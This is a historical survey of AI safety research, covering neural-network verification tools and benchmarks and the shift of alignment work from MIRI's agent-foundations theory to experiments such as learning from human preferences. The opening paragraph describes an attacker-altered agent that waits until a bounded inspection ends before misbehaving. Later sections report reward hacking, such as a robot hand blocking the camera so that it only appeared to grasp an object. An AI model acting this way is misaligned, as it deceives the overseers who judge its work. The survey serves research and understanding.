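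Finally, Nayebi considers an agent that an attacker has altered, and proves that no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever break the rules. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Designers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. According to Nayebi, an inspector can also check any agent efficiently over a limited number of steps, but an altered agent could wait until after those steps to misbehave.

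## Research agendas for verified AI from formal methods and industry, 2016–2020

Researchers studying assistance games and corrigible agents started with a formal problem and proved theorems about what a machine that solved it would do. Specialists in formal verification instead started with neural networks that engineers already wanted to put into cars and aircraft, and tried to prove particular facts about what those networks compute. Between 2016 and 2020, these specialists published research agendas, built the first practical proof tools for neural networks and started a competition to compare the tools.

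### The 2015 research priorities

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation headed by Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed it. The research it recommended appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016, first published in 2015), which divides the technical work into four parts:

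- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means ensuring that a system that meets them has no unwanted effects. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means keeping unauthorized people from manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still correct the system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

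A verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Validity can fail because φ is false or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

They also explain that AI is harder to verify than other software because designers fully know the machine an ordinary program runs on, but only partly know the world a robot moves around in. One option is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. For a water heater, such a proof would cover the code but not the water itself.

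The first half of the 2015 paper covers systems such as self-driving cars, and the second half applies the same four headings to much more capable AI. There, the verification section includes systems that modify themselves many times and cites the obstacle MIRI had found to trusting a successor of equal logical strength. The control section includes corrigibility.

### Five challenges for verified AI

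*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) is a more detailed agenda, written for a workshop on safety and control for AI. Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification. AI makes all three hard to write, and also makes it hard to compute whether the system meets the specification.

| Challenge | Why AI makes it harder | Proposed response |
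|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Designers cannot list everything that may happen in city traffic | Find the assumptions a proof needs, and have the system check them while it runs |
| Specifying correct behaviour | Tasks such as recognizing objects have no formal definition | Specify what the whole system must do, rather than each learned part |
| Modelling a system that learns | A network has a huge number of parameters and may keep changing | Replace the network with a simpler model, and have it explain its predictions |
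| Computing the answer | Cars combine software, physics and uncertain human behaviour | Develop randomized and quantitative methods, which can also generate training and test data |
| Building systems that are correct from the start | No theory covers systems that mix learned and ordinary parts | Derive parts from specifications and examples, and combine checks during design with checks in use |

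The three researchers revised the agenda in 2022, using an automatic emergency brake as their example. A camera produces an image, a neural network picks out the vehicles and pedestrians in it, and a controller brakes if one of them is too close.

To prove that the network detects pedestrians, an engineer would need a formula that takes the 1.8 million numbers in a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels and is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. It would have to settle cases such as a person half hidden by a van, or a life-size figure on a poster. Nobody can write such a formula, and if someone could, the car might use it in place of the network. In practice, engineers have a set of labelled photographs, which gives the right answer only for those photographs.

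Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest specifying the whole car, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is stated in terms of positions rather than pixels, and engineers can use it to work out what the detector must do. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and must stop 2 metres short of anything in its path. It covers 10 metres before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking. The detector must report a stationary obstacle before the car is 37 metres away from it, so missing the same obstacle at 100 metres does no harm.

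This avoids defining a pedestrian. But to prove that the detector meets the new requirement, engineers need a model of how objects 37 metres away look to the camera at dusk or in rain. They also need a model of the traffic. If that model lets other drivers do anything physically possible, one of them can always cause a crash, and the verifier rejects every design. A narrower model may leave out something that drivers do.

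Seshia and colleagues proposed having software identify the assumptions behind a proof in a form the car can monitor, though they had managed this only in simple cases. If a proof assumed that other cars never brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, for example, the car could leave a larger gap after measuring harder braking. The monitor relies on the car's sensors, so it would miss a fault that left the readings looking normal.

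By 2022 the group had tools for finding failures in simulated scenes and had applied them to industrial driving and aerospace systems. The group still knew of no provably safe system that used end-to-end deep reinforcement learning.

### How a proof about a network works

Researchers made faster progress on the narrower question of whether a fixed network's output stays within a given range for every input in a given range. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit that uses it, called a ReLU, is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

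Suppose that a network with two of these units raises an alarm when the water heater strays from its target temperature. The input x is the number of degrees above the target, so it is negative when the water is too cold. The output y is an alarm score:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

The specification is that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

The quickest method, interval bounds, pushes the whole range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2, but it does not establish the limit of 1.5.

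The true maximum is 1. The interval method overestimates it by assuming a and b can both be 1 at once, but a is 1 only when x is 1, and b is then 0. The method never accepts a false claim, but it fails to prove some true ones.

Splitting into cases removes the error. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The specification holds in both cases, so it holds for every x in the range.

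Once every unit is fixed as on or off, a network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to examine one by one.

The best current tools combine the two methods. They calculate bounds first, usually with a tighter method than plain intervals, and split a case only if the bounds are too loose. In the example, one split is enough. With x between 0 and 1, b is 0, and the interval method alone gives a maximum of 1.

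### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues were the first to prove useful properties of networks with hundreds of units. Earlier dedicated tools had managed only 10 or 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function while it searches for a network input that breaks the specification. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after fixing that unit five times. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables determined whether each of the others was on or off.

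The paper also proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For instance, if three inputs are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − their sum) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine such expressions to encode any puzzle of a type already known to be hard.

The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which engineers had replaced with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system advises the option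 with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied in just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes per network. Proving a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower took an average of 2.7 hours for each of 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours.

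Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation was large, the network was supposed to repeat that advisory or indicate that the conflict was over. After 11 hours, Reluplex produced an input for which the network did neither, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The engineers planned to retrain the network.

Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but this time the fault was in the specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was far away and slow. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which the team later decided was acceptable.

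The successful proofs cover the advice but don't show that following it prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left that to future work and suggested combining their method with earlier proofs about how the aircraft move. In the head-on example, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet or pass within a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second, so even correct advice at that moment would barely alter the aircraft's path.

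### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can state requirements for a collision-avoidance network in feet and degrees, but for images they usually settle for a more limited property, which is that no change up to a stated size can alter the network's answer for a given image. A proof of this property is known as certified robustness. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that lacked it. The network was more than 99% confident that a photograph showed a sloth, and after the brightness of each pixel changed by less than 1%, it was just as confident that the photograph showed a race car.

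Testing can miss such changes. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, put it this way: "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gave an example with a handwritten 8. A standard attack program, using 200 steps and ten restarts, found no small change that would make a network misread the digit. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read the 8 as a 2.

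Gowal and colleagues, all at DeepMind, used interval bounds during training as well as afterwards. For each training image, their program propagates the range of permitted changes through the network to find the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible score for each wrong answer. Training penalizes the network both when a wrong answer could outscore the correct one on these worst-case scores and when the network misclassifies the original image. The permitted change starts at zero and grows gradually, because training was unstable otherwise.

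Interval bounds worked for this, though other researchers had thought them too loose, because the training adjusts the weights until the bounds become tight. Someone could similarly redesign the alarm network so that its two units no longer loosen the bounds. Computing the bounds takes only about as long as running the network twice, so the team could train larger networks than its rivals.

The verified error is the share of test images for which the researchers could not prove that the network answers correctly under every permitted change:

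| Images | Permitted change to each pixel | Best earlier verified error | Verified error with interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10% of the brightness range | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30% of the brightness range | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 8 levels out of 255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet, reduced in size) | 1 level out of 255 | None | 93.87% |

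These are strong guarantees for digits. The ImageNet network was the first with any provable robustness on that dataset. The proof covered only about 6% of photographs, but the network still did much better than guessing, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

### DeepMind's programme and related work

In March 2019, Kohli's group at DeepMind described its wider programme of searching for inputs that violate a specification, training networks to satisfy it, and proving that they do. The group wanted to go beyond robustness to small changes in images and cover requirements such as avoiding catastrophic failures or obeying the laws of physics.

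In reinforcement learning, a second program learned to predict which situations would make an agent fail and concentrated the tests on those. Within minutes it found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or might have missed. Some agents that, on average, navigated mazes as well as people failed completely in certain very simple ones.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed another kind of guarantee, called randomized smoothing, which works for networks of any size. The computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. A small change to the original image can't shift the distribution of noisy copies much, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network gives one answer at least 99% of the time, the result stays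 the same for any change of total size up to about 1.16.

With this method, the three researchers certified 49% of full-size ImageNet photographs against changes of total size 0.5. This figure isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's 6%, because the two methods measure changes differently. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, shifts each by a third of one brightness level. The guarantee also applies to the voting procedure rather than the network, and has a small chance of being wrong because the computer estimates the majority from a sample.

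The American defence research agency DARPA also ran a programme called Assured Autonomy, which funded methods for checking vehicles with learned components before deployment and during operation.

### The verifier competition and the size of the networks

In 2020, verification researchers started VNN-COMP, an annual competition for their tools. The same year, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. That is more than 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000. The largest network in DeepMind's 2018 tests on CIFAR-10 had 17 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3.

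*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest in which each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organizers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and participants fix their settings before the final problems become public.

The latest results, from July 2026, are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

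The 94% figure applies to this set of problems, which the participants had chosen by vote, and is little evidence about networks in general. Progress on older problems is still clear. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which took Reluplex hours or days. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and some of those allow a change to just one pixel.

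The verifiers also make mistakes. One leading tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another, nnenum, gave 58. The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Eventually, they want tools to support each "yes" with a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants such as Lean already do.

Certified robustness has improved much less than speed. A set of problems from 2026 used some of the best certifiably robust image classifiers available. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, the better of the two networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49%, compared with 32.04% for DeepMind's 2018 network. The newer network correctly classifies only 57% of unaltered images, while ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90%.

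Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify because they multiply computed values together and use several functions more complicated than a ReLU. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark contains two networks with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. GPT-3 has more than two million times as many parameters as either network. The benchmark's designers shrank the networks and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The specification allows each pixel to change by one level out of 255.

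The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many of its inputs can vary, as well as on its size. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five input numbers vary, so there is much less to search. Researchers have also started trying to verify language models. For example, the developers of NeuralSAT published *ZonoGPT* in 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

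### What a faster verifier would not solve

A verifier that could handle a language model of any size would still need a specification. It could check that replacing a word in a question with a synonym never changes the answer, but a model that always explained how to make a poison would pass this check. It could also check that the model never prints any sentence on a list, but the model could express the same thing in other words. To check that the model never helps anyone hurt somebody else, the verifier would need a formal definition of helping and a formal account of what readers do with the answers.

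One of the competition's benchmarks shows how far current specifications for language are from this. Its designers wanted chatbots to recognize when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to disclose. They collected many versions of each question, some misspelled and some reworded by a language model. Another language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires a small classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all versions of each question.

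Ladner and colleagues report that this classifier has about 4,000 parameters and that tools can verify it within 20 seconds. The proof does not cover the language model that turns the words into numbers. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. Even when the classifier recognizes the question correctly, the chatbot's reply may be false.

Better algorithms and computers may overcome the first limit, and AI has already helped to write a verifier that came second in the competition. The second limit would remain even if verification were instant. Seshia and colleagues could avoid it for a car because keeping a certain distance from everything prevents most of the harm a car does. A general-purpose assistant can do harm in so many ways that no comparable rule is available. Kohli and colleagues accepted that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and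 proposed that systems learn specifications from partial descriptions and people's evaluations. The usefulness of a proof would then depend on how well the learned specification matched what people meant, which brings back the problem of an incorrect human model.

### How far these researchers shared the concerns of alignment

The 2015 priorities discussed superintelligent machines openly, but most of the later work on verifying neural networks did not. Seshia and colleagues drew their examples from driving and described their view as complementing other approaches to AI safety. Katz and colleagues wanted to certify collision-avoidance software for aircraft and had a grant from Intel.

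DeepMind was closer to the alignment researchers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, interviewed Kohli about his work. It introduced the interview by warning that single mistakes by future autonomous systems may have very large consequences, so even a small probability of failure would be unacceptable. This resembles Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs. But 80,000 Hours also distinguished Kohli's projects from those of other DeepMind researchers, who were studying agents' incentives, side effects and how to model rewards.

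The two groups were mostly looking for different faults. A robustness proof rules out rare inputs that make a network depart from its normal behaviour. Omohundro and Russell worried about a machine that would be dangerous even when behaving normally, because it competently pursued the wrong objective. If a network had learned such an objective, a robustness proof would show only that small changes to its input could not divert it from that objective.

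## Why alignment research turned from proofs to experiments, 2015–2022

MIRI's 2014 research agenda consisted of mathematical problems about ideal reasoners. By 2022 most alignment researchers were training neural networks and measuring how the networks behaved. Much of the argument behind this change is public because a grant-maker commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers, published many of them, and explained its doubts about the work at length.

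### What MIRI promised in 2014

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought the first question offered the most problems that people could start on at once. Under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", they listed four topics:

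- how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself
- how an ideal agent should make decisions
- how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted
- how to trust a successor more intelligent than oneself

Soares and Fallenstein did not think that tests alone could justify confidence in a machine smarter than people. In a 2002 experiment, a search program had to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. The circuit it found used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have included this solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter machines to find far stranger solutions.

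The agenda called for a formal understanding of what problem the machine was meant to solve, and of why that particular machine should be expected to solve it. It covered only the first part, because the second had to wait for a practical design. It did not promise a proof that a finished machine would be safe.

Like Yudkowsky a year earlier, Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description of general intelligence. They admitted that people in many fields had built working devices before having a theory, but thought this too dangerous for AI.

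### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to assess the value of this research. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda.

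Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in the HOL theorem prover did best in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, but noted that nobody had yet used the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than most safety research. They expected future AI to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped.

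The other two papers in that collection, both forerunners of logical induction, did worse. One set out conditions that a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements should eventually meet. A reviewer objected that the algorithm was slow and suspected that, as with logical induction, nobody could tell in general how long to wait for a reliable answer. An adviser added that a system could meet the conditions and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how good its options are and had also improved the performance of neural networks trained with Q-learning.

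The remaining paper dealt with predictions whose results arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof, and another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, later published clarifications of the proof.

Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. It gave this much partly because it was unsure of its judgement, since few qualified people had studied these problems for long. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in describing the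 alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

The reviewers saw only a small sample of MIRI's work. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff. Logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result, was still unpublished, and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* and published the predictions he had written down beforehand. He had given the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result about delays incorrect. He agreed that neither of the weaker papers was compelling on its own. One gave a method for respecting logical relationships between statements, and the other a method for learning from observed patterns. MIRI was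 interested because the two simple methods did not fit together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction.

Soares also agreed with an adviser that people would probably never prove strong claims about the AI systems they built. He said he disagreed with the advisers on two other points. He thought they greatly underestimated how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human system safe without understanding how it reasoned, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

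In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, mainly because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively.

### Dewey's objections and the replies

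Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, explained his doubts in more detail. He summarized the case for the research as an argument that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is capable enough. Without a satisfactory account of how it should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes in its design, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic, so they should work out such an account first.

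Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at only about 20%, assuming they did little other alignment research. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%. He gave three reasons:

- He had found no case in which anyone used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but that was a much weaker benefit.
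- Few AI researchers supported the work, including researchers who took the dangers of AI seriously.
- Another approach looked better to him. Developers could train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when a situation is unfamiliar.

Dewey saw a problem with his second reason, that few AI researchers supported MIRI's work. Few philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory either, yet he thought it was a major advance in philosophy and blamed the lack of support on social barriers and poor communication. He didn't think this explanation worked for AI researchers, because the reviewers had mostly understood the papers and had praised one of them.

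In a reply below the essay, Soares denied that an AI's code had to be "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He expected most serious design flaws to stop the system from working or to cause misalignment that developers would notice. He worried about small early decisions that would make a system very hard to align later. He gave the example of the C programming language, where programs still have security flaws because of a choice made in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length.

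Christiano, whose ideas Dewey was drawing on, had a very different view of small mistakes. He argued that even an AI with only a rough idea of what people want would know that they would object to being killed. If its first interpretation of their wishes was close to right, he thought, it would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its errors would shrink over time. In 2017 neither side had an advanced AI on which to test its view.

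One commenter suggested that Christiano's approach seemed more promising only because fewer people had looked for faults in it. Christiano accepted that it had received less criticism, but said it was also more concrete and so easier to criticize. He also pointed out that some of its problems would arise for MIRI too. Logical inductors, for example, can be unreliable in much the same ways as trained networks.

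### Four arguments for the same research

Five years later, people still disagreed about what the theory was supposed to do. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguished four arguments for it:

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, such as how a flawed decision rule could make an AI fail | It might also help people build dangerous AI sooner |
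| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research can clarify these ideas too, and a loose theory may not be enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too demanding for real machines |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI will behave, including a trained network | The same as for precise specification |

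"Deconfusion" is MIRI's term, and its staff mostly argued along these lines. They compared building aligned AI without such clarity to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

The last two arguments require theories of very different scope. For precise specification, a theory need only explain one specially designed machine, but for prediction it must also cover machines that their own developers don't understand. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the research on the basis of prediction, though some critics, including Dewey, seemed to assume that prediction was the goal. Dewey's point about AIXI therefore counts heavily against a theory meant to describe existing AI systems, but less against research meant only to clear up confusions.

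### A programme built on existing systems

All four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016. Their co-authors were John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google. The paper uses the example of a cleaning robot to describe five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- Reward hacking: it covers a mess so that it no longer sees one.
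- Limited supervision: it has to learn what people want although they can check only some of its work.
- Unsafe exploration: it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Unfamiliar conditions: it uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Theorists had already studied several of the problems described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016). For example, a cleaning robot that covers a mess to hide it from its own camera has the same effect as an agent using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which changes what the agent observes. But "Concrete Problems" proposed experiments. To study side effects, researchers could have an agent push a block through rooms full of vases, arranged differently each time, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told to.

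A commenter on Dewey's essay criticised the reviews because the advisers had similar backgrounds. All four worked in machine learning or favoured solutions based on it, and two were by then employed at OpenAI. OpenAI had received a grant from Open Philanthropy without a comparable public review by theorists. This is a fair criticism of the process, but it doesn't show that the advisers were wrong about the papers, and Soares conceded several of the papers' faults.

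Later in 2016, Christiano made a general case for what he called "prosaic" alignment. He thought people might build AI as capable as humans without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, for example by using larger neural networks and more training. Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that Christiano was arguing against people who thought nobody could do useful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and against people who thought AI of this kind would probably be impossible to align.

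Known methods gave the first group something definite to study. The second group also had a reason to try, because clearly showing that such systems could not be aligned would be a strong argument against building them.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents for tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily define, such as a backflip. Their method repeats four steps:

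1. The agent acts in a simulated world.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A neural network learns to predict rewards that would explain these choices.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn more of the predicted reward.

The human model is a simple formula. Let R(A) and R(B) be the total predicted rewards for two clips. Then:

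probability that the person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If R(A) is 3 and R(B) is 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person picks A. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to 84%. If the person picks B, training adjusts the network to predict less reward for A and more for B.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. The researchers also tried seven Atari games, using 5,500 human comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded the agent for catching up with other cars before it had passed any. In Q*bert, the agent trained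 on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips people compared were confusing to watch.

The experiments also revealed faults. When the researchers collected all the comparisons early on rather than throughout training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going forever. OpenAI also described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

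Stuart Russell had hoped to prove that people would be better off with a machine that learned what they wanted. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a way to train machines from human feedback, but offers no such proof. The method can fail when the people giving feedback cannot see what is happening. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

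### Why researchers moved

The new approach attracted people partly because they could use it on existing AI systems. An experiment could also show within days that an idea was wrong. The researchers learned from the Pong agent's endless rallies that they had to keep asking for feedback during training. By contrast, MIRI's critics and defenders could not agree on what would count as evidence that work on logical uncertainty made AI safer.

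The method also improved along with the systems, whereas a theory of ideal agents did not become easier to apply as networks grew. From 2019 OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. This led to InstructGPT in 2022. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

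Jan Leike's career shows the change. As a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter, he studied AIXI, whose weights for possible worlds depend on the programming language used to describe them. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that some languages make AIXI behave absurdly. For instance, it may start out convinced that any departure from a fixed routine would end all reward forever. As long as the routine keeps bringing in some reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

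In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a theoretical paper about ideal agents that must predict one another. A year later Leike co-wrote the paper on human preferences and was the lead author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*. At DeepMind he then developed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable AI. Ngo, who was also at DeepMind, recalls a 2019 talk in which Leike argued that human-level AI might be only about six years away. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and worked on InstructGPT.

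Christiano followed a similar path. He helped write MIRI's 2013 paper on truth in probabilistic logic, and in 2015 he and two MIRI researchers published work on agents that reason about one another. In 2017 he was the lead author of the paper on human preferences.

Experimenters still used some theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AIs to debate each other, with a person as the judge. They used a result from complexity theory to argue that debate could help a judge with limited time. Such a judge can check an answer that comes with a short proof. If both sides of a debate play perfectly, the judge can also settle much harder questions, such as who wins certain complicated games. But the theorem assumes the judge makes no mistakes, so the researchers still needed experiments to learn how well people would judge debates.

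By 2021 the change was visible in the field's research agendas. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) starts from the risks of large machine learning models and divides the work into making them robust, monitoring them, steering them, and reducing the dangers of their use. Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) restates the case for worrying about misaligned goals in terms of how developers train networks.

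### MIRI changes course

MIRI had also tried working on machine learning, and announced a second agenda on the subject in May 2016. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk from that year, predicts problems by assuming that current systems keep getting better at their tasks. For example, if an AI writes stories and people reward the good ones, they may find it hard to judge what they are rewarding.

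In 2017 MIRI began another project, which MIRI (2018) described as a search for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that produces today's neural networks. The researchers wanted systems whose reasoning would be transparent from the start. They did not want to focus on making existing networks more robust, because they thought an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. They wrote software to test their ideas and hired engineers, but kept the results secret by default. Soares wrote that nobody on the project expected the research to die soon.

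Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the underlying theory. He also thought progress had been too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

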